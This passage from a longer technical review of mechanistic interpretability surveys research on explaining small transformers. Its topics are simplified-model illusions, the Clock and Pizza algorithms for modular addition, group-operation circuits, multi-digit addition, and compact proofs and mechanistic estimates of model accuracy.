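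The proposal makes most sense when a global account of the model already exists. For an attention-only one-layer model, path expansion gives an exact account, but it has billions of entries. A reader has to simplify it to use it, and most ways of simplifying a model involve deciding which inputs matter.

### Simplified models outside their training data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) replaced part of a trained transformer with a simpler version. They then checked whether the simplified model made the same predictions as the original, both on familiar inputs and on new kinds of input.

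Friedman and colleagues first trained models with two layers and one head per layer on 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The trained models got nearly everything right on arrangements of brackets absent from the training data, and about 75% right on strings with deeper nesting. The researchers then collected the second layer's queries and keys on 1,000 training strings, and kept only the directions in which these vectors varied most. Reducing the vectors from 32 dimensions to four left almost 100% of the predictions unchanged on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the simplified model's predictions often differed from those of the original, which still got them right.

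The large directions mostly captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. On familiar strings, this was nearly always enough to find the right bracket. On new strings, the simplified head tended to attend to a bracket whose depth was off by an even number, because it had lost the finer differences between depths. Anyone who had explained the original head using only those four dimensions would have underestimated how well it handles new strings.

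Simplifying without data can also mislead. Friedman and colleagues tried giving all the attention to the highest-scoring token, which requires no sample of inputs. The simplified model matched the original well on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so a reader who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handled deep nesting. Shlegeris's advice to use the data and Olah's to look beyond it both have some support, since this failure came from ignoring how attention spreads on real inputs and the other came from the choice of data.

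The gap was smaller but still present in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The worst case was a head that seems to help with induction. When a word had occurred earlier in the file, simplifying this one head left 75% of the model's correct predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in another language. They found no clear gap for Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. They also found no gap on one of their tests with artificial commands.

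These models all have more than one layer, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Their results don't affect the exact tables of a one-layer model, which can't diverge from the model because they are the model in another form. The results do matter for attempts to summarize those tables by keeping only the largest parts, because a direction can be small when it is seldom needed in the training texts and still determine the model's output on texts where it is needed.

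Later studies found related problems in circuits, the small sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behavior. Zhang, Geng and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested several circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, replacing the rest of the model with average activations. The circuits gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. This is a serious shortcoming for explaining mistakes like "keep it in bay". *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes cases in which a standard measure of faithfulness gives a higher score to the circuit that does worse on held-out inputs.

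*Certified Circuits* (2026) selects circuits with a mathematical guarantee of stability. On two image models and GPT-2, these circuits were smaller than those found without the guarantee and worked better on unfamiliar inputs, so part of the gap may come from careless selection. But whether a simplified stand-in has learned a model's mechanism or only copies its behavior is still an open problem, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field.

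### What both sides accept

Olah and Shlegeris agree about competition for attention, and both also think that looking at data makes a model much easier to understand. Neither disputes that the weights determine what the model does on every text, including texts nobody has written. A commenter on their exchange suggested that data might be needed only because the model's function is very complicated to describe without it, which is consistent with both positions.

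Their disagreement is about what a finished explanation should cover. Limiting an explanation to typical inputs loses nothing if the aim is to account for a model's performance on its training data, and even a mathematical proof can be limited this way. But the limit excludes the cases that matter most for ruling out dangerous behavior in unforeseen situations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes a middle position. Finding a definite algorithm inside a model may justify some confidence about untested inputs, but researchers first have to check that the algorithm's parts are also present on inputs other than the ones they used to find it.

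A researcher at Redwood asked Olah whether studying a real language model on a narrow task was any better than studying a small model trained only on that task. Olah said he might prefer the small model. In a large model, other circuits may overlap with the one being studied and become active only on other text, whereas a model trained on a single task has no other tasks that need circuits. Adhikari's name-repetition task, for example, has 60 valid sequences, and a researcher can check an explanation on all of them. There are 156 other ways to fill the three name slots, such as with three different names, but the model was never trained to do anything in particular with those.

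## Which one-layer models trained on algorithmic tasks have been explained?

Several groups have trained small models on a single task, as Olah suggested, and then tried to work out everything those models do. The best-known case is modular addition. Adding two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113 means adding them as usual, then subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this and claimed to have fully reverse-engineered the algorithm it learned.

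The model has four attention heads followed by an MLP layer of 512 neurons, so the 2021 claim about attention-only models doesn't cover it. Its input is always three tokens, the two numbers and an equals sign, and only the prediction at the equals sign counts. There are 12,769 possible inputs, and training used 30% of them. The model soon got every training example right while failing on the others. It got nearly all the others right too only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay researchers call grokking. It had never seen the answers to those inputs, so it must have learned some procedure for addition.

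### Addition as rotation

If the numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock, each number corresponds to an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. Angles wrap around after a full turn, just as sums do in modular addition.

The model represents the angle of a number $a$ by its cosine and sine, $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$. Here $w = 2\pi k/113$, and the whole number $k$, the frequency, is how many times the numbers go around the circle. The model combines the two angles using the identities

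$$
\begin{aligned}
\cos w(a+b) &= \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb\\
\sin w(a+b) &= \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb .
\end{aligned}
$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a logit proportional to

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc .$$

This is 1 if $c$ is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, the angles of 3 and 6 are 154.3° and 308.6°. They add up to 462.9°, which is 102.9° after a full turn, the angle of 2. The model never computes this angle directly. It gets the cosine, −0.22, from (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78), and the sine, 0.97, in the same way. These are the resulting logits, along with those from a second circle at frequency 2:

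| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Each frequency alone gives the right answer the highest score, but only by 0.38. The next-highest answers differ between the two frequencies, so adding the scores increases the lead to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter more with 113 numbers. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112 and a full turn is 113. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990.

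### Where the products come from

The identities multiply something that depends on $a$ by something that depends on $b$. No list of skip-trigrams can do this task, for much the same reason that none can tell whether a row of letters has an even number of A's. A list only adds separate contributions from $a$ and $b$, so over all inputs the right answers would get no higher a total score than the answers that are one too high.

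The heads get around this through competition for attention. The current token is always the equals sign, which gives itself at most 0.4% of the attention on average, so $a$ and $b$ compete for nearly all of it. In each head, the score of a number follows a wave at a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention on $a$ is close to

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb) + \beta(\sin wa - \sin wb),$$

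which explains 98–99% of its variance in each head. To see why this helps, leave out the sine part and suppose that full attention to a number adds its cosine to some direction of the residual stream. The head's output in that direction is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos wa + \cos wb) + \alpha(\cos wa - \cos wb)^2 ,$$

and expanding the square gives a term with $\cos wa \cos wb$.

Two of the four heads form products like this, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have nearly identical OV circuits but opposite attention patterns. If one gives 0.7 of its attention to $a$ and 0.3 to $b$, the other gives 0.3 and 0.7, so together they add the full effect of both numbers. Nanda and colleagues think the pair just makes the embeddings larger, though someone who studied either head alone would probably look for a purpose in its attention pattern. The remaining products have to come from the MLP layer.

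### Four lines of evidence

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform to the embedding matrix to split its weights into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present in significant amounts, and the later parts of the model used five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Next, Nanda and colleagues multiplied $W_U$ by $W_{\text{out}}$ to get a table of how much each neuron promotes each answer. This table has 113 rows and 512 columns, so its rank could be as high as 113, but it is approximately 10. A cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies reproduce the table with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. They then ran the model on its inputs and found that the neurons' outputs along these ten directions were approximately multiples of $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, which explained 93–98% of the variance. Five waves of the form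 $\cos w(a+b-c)$ explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two of them, explained more than 85% of the variance.

Finally, they changed parts of the model and measured its loss on inputs it hadn't seen in training. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the model | Loss |
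| --- | --- |
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The model performs slightly better when everything the explanation leaves out is removed. Removing the parts the explanation includes makes it perform worse than guessing. Four more models with different random starting points passed similar tests, although each used its own set of three or four frequencies.

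This is strong evidence, and much of it comes from the weights. The embeddings, the heads' scores and the table mapping neurons to answers are all fixed products of matrices. But Nanda and colleagues found by running the model that the neurons produce $\cos w(a+b)$. They didn't explain how the neurons compute this from their inputs.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* and showed that similar models can use another one. They trained models to add modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention to give both numbers equal weight, which prevents the heads from multiplying anything.

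These models average the two points on the circle instead. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction is half the sum of the two angles, or exactly opposite to that. For 3 and 6 modulo 7, it lies at 231.4°. Doubling this gives 462.9°, the same angle as before, so the answer is 2. Being off by half a turn doesn't matter, because doubling makes it a full turn. All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, so each answer gets two opposite slices of the disc. Zhong and colleagues therefore called this algorithm the Pizza. Its logits are

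$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c),$$

where the first factor is the distance of the average from the centre.

This factor is the algorithm's weakness because it varies between pairs of numbers. It is 1 for 3 + 3 modulo 7 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so the average can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. A model therefore needs several circles that fail on different pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a model with fixed attention, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

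For individual circles in this model, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The correct answer's logit also depended strongly on $a-b$, whereas in a model with ordinary attention it hardly did. Zhong and colleagues then trained models with a mixture of fixed and learned attention. As the share of learned attention rose, the models' behavior changed quite sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like, and this change happened at a higher share in wider models.

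Many models fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached full accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that met a strict test for being circular. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work, so they did not explain most of the successful models.

### What the neurons do

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the MLP layer doubles the angle in Pizza models. They found that each neuron works mainly at one frequency, responds most strongly when the average lies in a particular direction, and promotes the answers at twice that angle.

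Here is a small invented version with eight neurons, whose preferred directions are 45° apart. The input is again 3 + 6 modulo 7, with the average at 231.4°. Each neuron's input is the cosine of the angle between the average and its preferred direction (ignoring the distance from the centre, which affects all neurons equally). ReLU turns off the four neurons whose input is negative. The others are:

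| Preferred direction | Activation | Angle it promotes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 180° | 0.62 | 0° |
| 225° | 0.99 | 90° |
| 270° | 0.78 | 180° |
| 315° | 0.11 | 270° |

If we draw each activation as an arrow at the angle it promotes and add the arrows, the total points to 100.2°. The correct answer, 2, is at 102.9°, and the nearest other answers are at 51.4° and 154.3°, so the model would answer 2.

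With more neurons, the sum gets closer to an integral that gives the correct result exactly:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} - \varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc - 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c).$$

Each neuron contributes something like the area of one rectangle under the curve. In the model that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum of these contributions differed from the integral by 3–5%. They proved a much looser limit on this error without trying every input.

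They trained 150 more models. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, apart from neurons that were mostly constant. Among these 100, the integral's error was below 10% for 82% of the combinations of model and frequency.

Yip and colleagues also found that the Pizza formula was incomplete. Their main model had fixed attention, yet its logits fit the Clock formula better, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza formula. The reason is that most neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. It adds an amount proportional to

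$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c),$$

which favours the right answer most when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, exactly where the Pizza is weak. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the first factor, including its minus sign, is 0.90. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these extra circles and worked out this formula, but they concluded that the circles played no significant role in the final predictions. One therefore can't identify the algorithm from the logits alone, because a Pizza with these corrections looks like a Clock.

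### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one strategy. This strategy resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

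A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but a wave can still narrow down the answer. In the table for 3 + 6 modulo 7, the first frequency gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, and the second to 2, 5 and 6. Only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. They proved that, if frequencies are chosen at random, the number of frequencies needed to clearly separate the right answer from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about that rate.

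This description is true of both algorithms because it leaves out how the network computes the waves. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, makes the stronger claim that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur naturally in trained networks.

In that version, attention combines the angles before the neurons receive their inputs, so those inputs should place every pair $(a, b)$ on a circle, at the angle of its sum. If attention only averages, the pairs should fill a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested a "Clock" model and a "Pizza" model that Zhong and colleagues had published. For the group of neurons they plotted from each model, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance in the inputs, and the pairs formed a disc in both cases. The neurons in both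 models also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together.

This is good evidence that attention doesn't finish the addition by itself, but it is weaker evidence against Nanda and colleagues' account, which attributed the multiplication to attention and the MLP layer together. It also doesn't explain why models with fixed and learned attention behaved so differently when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle. A product term could account for less than 1% of the variance and still affect the logits, so the 99% figure doesn't rule out some multiplication by attention.

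### Rearranging five objects

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. They tested it most thoroughly on these rearrangements, using a network with an MLP layer but no attention.

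In this account, the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Mathematicians call this a representation. The simplest one here, the sign, is a single number: 1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. To score a possible answer, the network multiplies the combined matrix by the matrix that undoes that answer, then adds up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when the two matrices cancel and leave the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the total is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

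The main network used the sign and another representation made of 4-by-4 matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and keeping only the part they explained reduced the loss by 70%. The embeddings had a rank of 17 out of a possible 120, which matches the 16 entries of a 4-by-4 matrix plus one for the sign.

According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions but found circuits based on cosets, not matrix multiplication. One coset, for example, is the set of 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. A network could combine such sets directly. If one rearrangement moves the first object to third place, and the next moves whatever is third to fifth place, together they move the first object to fifth place.

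The tests that Chughtai and colleagues used can't easily distinguish the two explanations, because they show which information the network uses but not whether it multiplies matrices with that information. A yes-or-no fact about a rearrangement, such as whether it moves the first object to third place, can also be written as a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of the rearrangement's 4-by-4 matrix. Neurons that only checked for sets of rearrangements defined by facts like this would therefore appear to use the 4-by-4 representation. The embeddings could also have the same low rank.

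McCracken and colleagues treat the coset circuits as evidence for their theory, since ordinary cosets are a special case of approximate ones. They still present the theory as a conjecture for group operations other than modular addition.

### Adding ordinary numbers

*Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer that adds two five-digit numbers without a modulus. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to predict the first digits before it has written the later digits that could carry into them.

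In their account, the model computes each digit of the answer almost independently, using three heads. One head adds the pair of digits in that position and ignores any carry. Another classifies the sum of the pair to the right as 10 or more, exactly 9, or less than 9. A sum of 9 matters because a carry from further right would turn it into 10. The third head checks whether the next pair to the right produces that carry. This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and the MLP layer looks up the correct digit for each.

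This algorithm can see only two places to the right. It can add 45 and 55 correctly, but it should fail on 445 + 555:

| Answer digit | Sum of its own pair | Next pair to the right | Pair after that | Algorithm gives | Correct digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Units | 10 | none | none | 0 | 0 |

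Quirke and Barez report that the model has a high loss on such questions, as their analysis predicted, even though they had made these questions more common in training. This is a success for the explanation, because few of the 10 billion possible questions have long chains of carries. The published numbers give the prediction limited support, though. The average loss across all questions with a sum of 9 is less than 0.001, lower than the 0.021 for questions without carries, and Quirke and Barez call these averages not very informative. Their training curves show the failure more clearly.

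Much of the explanation comes from switching off parts of the running model. Quirke and Barez replaced the output of each head in turn with its average. For the head that adds the digit's own pair, this raised the loss on questions without carries from 0.05 to 3.7. For either of the other heads, it raised the loss only to 0.08. They showed that the MLP layer is large enough to look up 60 combinations, but did not prove that it does so. They also didn't work out how the model computes the first two digits of the answer. They chose three heads because this gave the clearest attention patterns. With two heads, one head did several jobs, and with four, two heads seemed to share a job.

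### How much this resembles language

Researchers already know the rule these models are supposed to follow. Nanda and colleagues could check whether the neurons produced $\cos w(a+b)$ because they knew that the answer depends only on $a+b$. They could also check all 12,769 possible inputs. No short rule produces a language model's training text, and even the tiny 2026 model has far too many possible inputs to try.

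The tokens are simpler as well. Numbers have a natural order, so a Fourier transform makes the embedding matrix readable, but a vocabulary containing "keep", "lambda" and "nbsp" has no such order. Each model also does only one task. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use many more circuits for much harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work.

The part an explanation leaves out may matter more in a language model than in a model trained on modular addition. In modular addition, the 5% of the variance that the five waves don't explain is mostly noise, and dropping it improves the predictions. In a language model, an unexplained 5% could include thousands of separate facts, such as which surname follows "Barack".

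## How could the degree of understanding be measured?

Nanda and colleagues explained 95% of the variance. Such figures measure how closely an explanation reproduces a model, but not how much simpler it is than the model. A full copy of the weights would score 100% without explaining anything, so a better measure has to give higher scores to shorter explanations as well as more accurate ones.

One possible measure is the length of a proof that the model is accurate. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argued that someone who understands a model should be able to prove its accuracy with much less computation than checking every input would take. They tried this on one-layer attention-only models, the kind that the 2021 claim is about.

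### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 models from different random seeds. Each model has a single attention head, a width of 32, and no normalization or biases, for a total of 8,320 weights. Its input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and it has to output the largest. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, and each model was trained on less than 2.5% of them. On average, the models got 99.92% of all inputs right.

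The QK and OV tables have only 64 rows and columns, so a person can look through them. In the QK table, a number's score hardly depends on the current token, which is the last of the four numbers. The score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40. The OV table copies the number that gets the attention. On average, full attention to a number raises its own logit by about 22 more than it raises any other.

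Suppose the input is 12, 41, 40, 7. The head puts about 0.77 of its attention on 41, 0.23 on 40 and almost none on the other two. This adds about 17 to the logit of 41 and 5 to the logit of 40, so the model outputs 41. Position and the direct path from the last number to the logits have little effect. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

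This explanation is short and seems complete. To find out how much it leaves out, Gross and colleagues turned it into proofs. Each proof combines a program that computes a number from a model's weights with a mathematical argument that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. For a given set of weights and an explanation, the measure therefore gives two results, the guaranteed accuracy and the length of the proof.

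Anyone can prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy in two ways without understanding the model. One is to run the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. The other uses the fact that accuracy can't be below 0%, which takes no computation. Running the model on only some of the inputs gives bounds on a straight line between these two, as Gross pointed out in 2025 in episode 40 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. For example, running it on half of the inputs can guarantee an accuracy of up to 50%. An explanation is useful if it leads to a proof that guarantees a higher accuracy than this line does for the same amount of computation.

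### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

The first saving needs very little understanding. As in the four-string puzzle, whether a single head scores one answer above another depends on the sign of a sum with one term per token. If we ignore position for now, the sum for the input 10, 30, 50, 20 is halfway between the sums for 10, 10, 50, 20 and for 30, 30, 50, 20. So if the model scores 50 above the same other answer on both of those inputs, it must also do so on the original.

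The program therefore only needs to check inputs made of the largest number, the last number and copies of one other number. There are 87,360 ways to choose these three numbers, compared with 16.8 million possible inputs. For each choice, the program assumes the worst possible order, to allow for any effect of position. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The accuracy it guarantees averages 95.3%, and it uses about a four-millionth of the computation of brute force.

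To run in less than cubic time, the program can no longer look at all combinations of three numbers. It can still look at pairs, such as the 2,080 possible pairs of largest and last number, but for everything else it has to consider many numbers at once. If the largest number is 50, for example, it might group all the numbers up to 45. It then combines the most attention that any of them receives with the most harmful effect that any of them has on the logits, even if these belong to different numbers. If 50 still has the highest logit, all inputs that combine 50 with numbers from this group count as correct. Inputs with a number from 46 to 49 count as errors, even if the model gets them right.

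This works only because smaller numbers get much less attention, whatever the last number is, a fact the cubic proof didn't need. Even so, treating each part of the model separately weakens the guarantee a lot. Suppose that one part adds 10 to the right answer's lead when the last number is odd and 0 when it is even, while another part subtracts between 9 and 11 when it is odd and changes the lead by at most 1 when it is even. The total is always between −1 and 1. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives 0 − 11 = −11, because the first worst case assumes an even last number and the second an odd one. Averaging the second part for odd and for even numbers, and adding those averages to the first part before taking the worst case, gives −1. A similar trick raised the guarantee of the basic subcubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

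These are some of the proofs, with averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | Nothing | $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The paths through the model add, and one token decides the answer | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | Larger numbers get more attention, whatever the last number is | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
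| Subcubic, simplified QK table | Attention scores depend almost entirely on size | $2^{22}$ (4 million) | 67.5% |
| The same, without multiplying out the QK matrices | The same | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 31.6% |

Simplifying the QK table saves no work in a model this small. The work grows more slowly with the model's dimensions for the simplified table than for the full one, so simplifying would save work only in larger models.

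Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them subcubic. They had worked out the explanation on one model, but the same strategies gave similar guarantees for the other 150. The strategies also scale to longer inputs. For models that take 20 numbers, checking every input would take about $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3, but the cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

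### Does a short proof show understanding?

Gross and colleagues compared the strategies by counting how many numbers someone who accepts a proof's explanation would still have to look up. Brute force treats the model as an arbitrary table with 64 logits for each input, which comes to about a billion numbers. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the subcubic proofs leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained, and Gross and colleagues concluded that compact proofs both require and provide understanding.

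Part of this correlation is built in, because a program that looks up fewer numbers usually does less arithmetic. Comparing models gives more convincing evidence. The explanation treats the QK table as a single pattern, with the score depending only on size. This is nearly true of all the models, but closer to true for some than for others. When Gross and colleagues applied the same type of proof to every model, those whose tables were closer to the single pattern tended to get better guarantees. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantees. Each proof took the same amount of computation, so the better guarantees came from the explanation being more accurate for those models.

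The proofs can also reveal a gap in an explanation. Gross and colleagues never found a way to check the OV circuit without multiplying out its matrices. They could see that the head copies, but they couldn't explain how matrices of width 32 copy 64 different numbers. The explanation of the copying heads in the 2021 language models has the same gap, since "it copies" summarizes the table well but doesn't show how the weights produce it.

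A low guarantee is harder to interpret, because a shorter proof discards more detail however good the explanation is. This is why, across all the strategies, the proofs that used more understanding had worse guarantees. The fair comparison is between proofs of similar length, and among those, more accurate explanations gave better guarantees.

### Noise without structure

Most of the loss in the shortest proofs comes from parts of the model that do nothing useful. In the QK table, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one. According to Gross, keeping only the main pattern probably improves the model slightly. But the rest of the table isn't zero, so a proof has to show that it can't harm the model's performance.

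The difficulty is easiest to see with random numbers. The QK table is a product of four matrices. Suppose every entry of those matrices is +1 or −1, chosen at random. With a width of 32, each entry of the product is a sum of $32^3 = 32{,}768$ terms, each +1 or −1. Most of these terms cancel, so the total is typically about 181 in magnitude. But someone who knows only the sizes of the original entries, and hasn't multiplied the matrices, has to allow for a total as large as 32,768.

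Gross and colleagues call errors of this kind structureless. When they remove the main patterns from each matrix, the small remainder looks random, and the remainders stay small when multiplied together. No known rule guarantees this in advance, so a proof that avoids the multiplication has to assume that the errors all reinforce one another. The guarantee therefore falls from 67.5% to 31.6% in the last row of the table, and a cruder version of the same proof guarantees almost nothing.

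In a one-layer attention-only model, one can simply multiply the matrices. Gross told Filan that this doesn't take much compute even in a large model. It stops working when there are neurons between the matrices, because a small error can switch a neuron on or off. One would then have to consider all the ways the neurons could interact, which soon takes as much compute as running the model on every input.

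### Leaving out rare inputs

The proofs above group inputs and assume the worst case for each group. For long inputs, it can be better to prove that such cases are rare.

An input of four numbers can contain one 63 and at most three 62s. The 63 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as each 62, so it gets slightly more than three 62s combined. If a head with the same preferences had to find the largest of 20 numbers, and the input was one 63 and nineteen 62s, the 63 would get only 15% of the attention and the model would answer 62. Four 62s would be enough to cause this mistake. But only about one random input in 5,000 contains its largest number once and the next number down at least four times, so training would do little to correct the mistake.

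A proof can estimate how common these inputs are without listing them. Fix the largest number, the last number and a wrong answer. The model prefers the wrong answer only if a sum $X_1 + \dots + X_K$ is positive, where each term depends on one of the $K$ numbers. If those numbers are independent, then for any positive $\lambda$,

$$P(X_1 + \dots + X_K > 0) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda X_1}\bigr]\cdots \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\lambda X_K}\bigr].$$

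This is a Chernoff bound. It holds because $e^{\lambda X}$ is greater than 1 whenever $X$ is positive, and because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. With 20 numbers, the right-hand side takes at most 1,280 evaluations, whereas there are $64^{20}$ inputs. Adding up these bounds over all wrong answers gives an upper bound on the model's total error rate. The positions that hold the largest number need separate treatment because fixing the largest number makes the others slightly dependent.

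A proof like this is valid, but it relies on knowing exactly how often each input occurs, which is easy for random numbers. Words in a text are not independent, and nobody has a formula for their frequencies, so the method can't be applied directly to a language model.

Gross and colleagues' proofs depend less on the frequencies. They bound the accuracy on each group of inputs, then add up the bounds, weighting each by how common its group is. One can therefore reuse a proof for a different distribution by changing the frequencies, although the guarantee may be poor if the new distribution favors groups that the proof handles badly. This is close to Olah's idea of binding a global account to a distribution afterwards.

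### Beyond the largest number

Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross later used proofs to check explanations of networks that learn group operations. Gross told Filan that the work has two parts. The first is to write down an idealized network and use the group's symmetry to show that it gets the right answer, which is elegant and takes very little computation. The second is to prove a limit on how far the real network can differ from the ideal one. This part takes nearly all of the computation, and it turned out to need the same techniques that Gross and colleagues had developed for the largest-number task.

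Proofs could also help settle whether networks that learn rearrangements multiply matrices or combine cosets. Gross suggested writing equally detailed proofs from the different accounts to see which gives the better guarantee. A proof based on an account that describes the wrong computation should need larger error terms.

The guarantees for modular addition were not very tight, and Gross traced this to something he hadn't understood. Yip and colleagues had shown that the neurons approximate an integral by summing the areas of rectangles. They knew where the rectangles were but not why these positions made the approximation so good. Some rectangles are too large and others too small, so the errors mostly cancel. Without an explanation of the cancellation, the proof has to assume that the errors accumulate.

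Gross said that the project began as an attempt to prove things about neural networks and became mainly a way to grade explanations. He thought the field was doing badly by that standard. He didn't expect anyone to find compact proofs about current large models as deployed, except ones that run the model on nearly every input and merge a few near-identical cases, such as two capitalizations of the same word. He saw no fundamental obstacle to finding compact proofs if the stakes were high enough for developers to retrain a model to fit a partial explanation, though he expected it to be very difficult.

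### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, does without the guarantee. Its researchers try to predict a model's accuracy from its structure. They call this prediction a mechanistic estimate and count it as the explanation. If a model chooses among ten answers, 10% is a very crude mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, and a better one would use the weights.

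The method takes a model and a description of its inputs and returns one number. The researchers score it by comparing its squared error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is a strong baseline. For a model that is right 95.3% of the time, 1,000 random inputs typically give an estimate within about 0.7 percentage points, and 100,000 within about 0.07. A few hundred random inputs would also estimate the accuracy of the largest-of-four models far more precisely than the cubic proof does, although they couldn't guarantee it.

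If an estimate from the weights is as accurate as one from a given number of samples, then knowing the model's structure is as informative as seeing that many examples. Such an estimate might also be useful where sampling fails. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, testing a million random inputs will probably not reveal it, but an estimate from the weights might still detect it.

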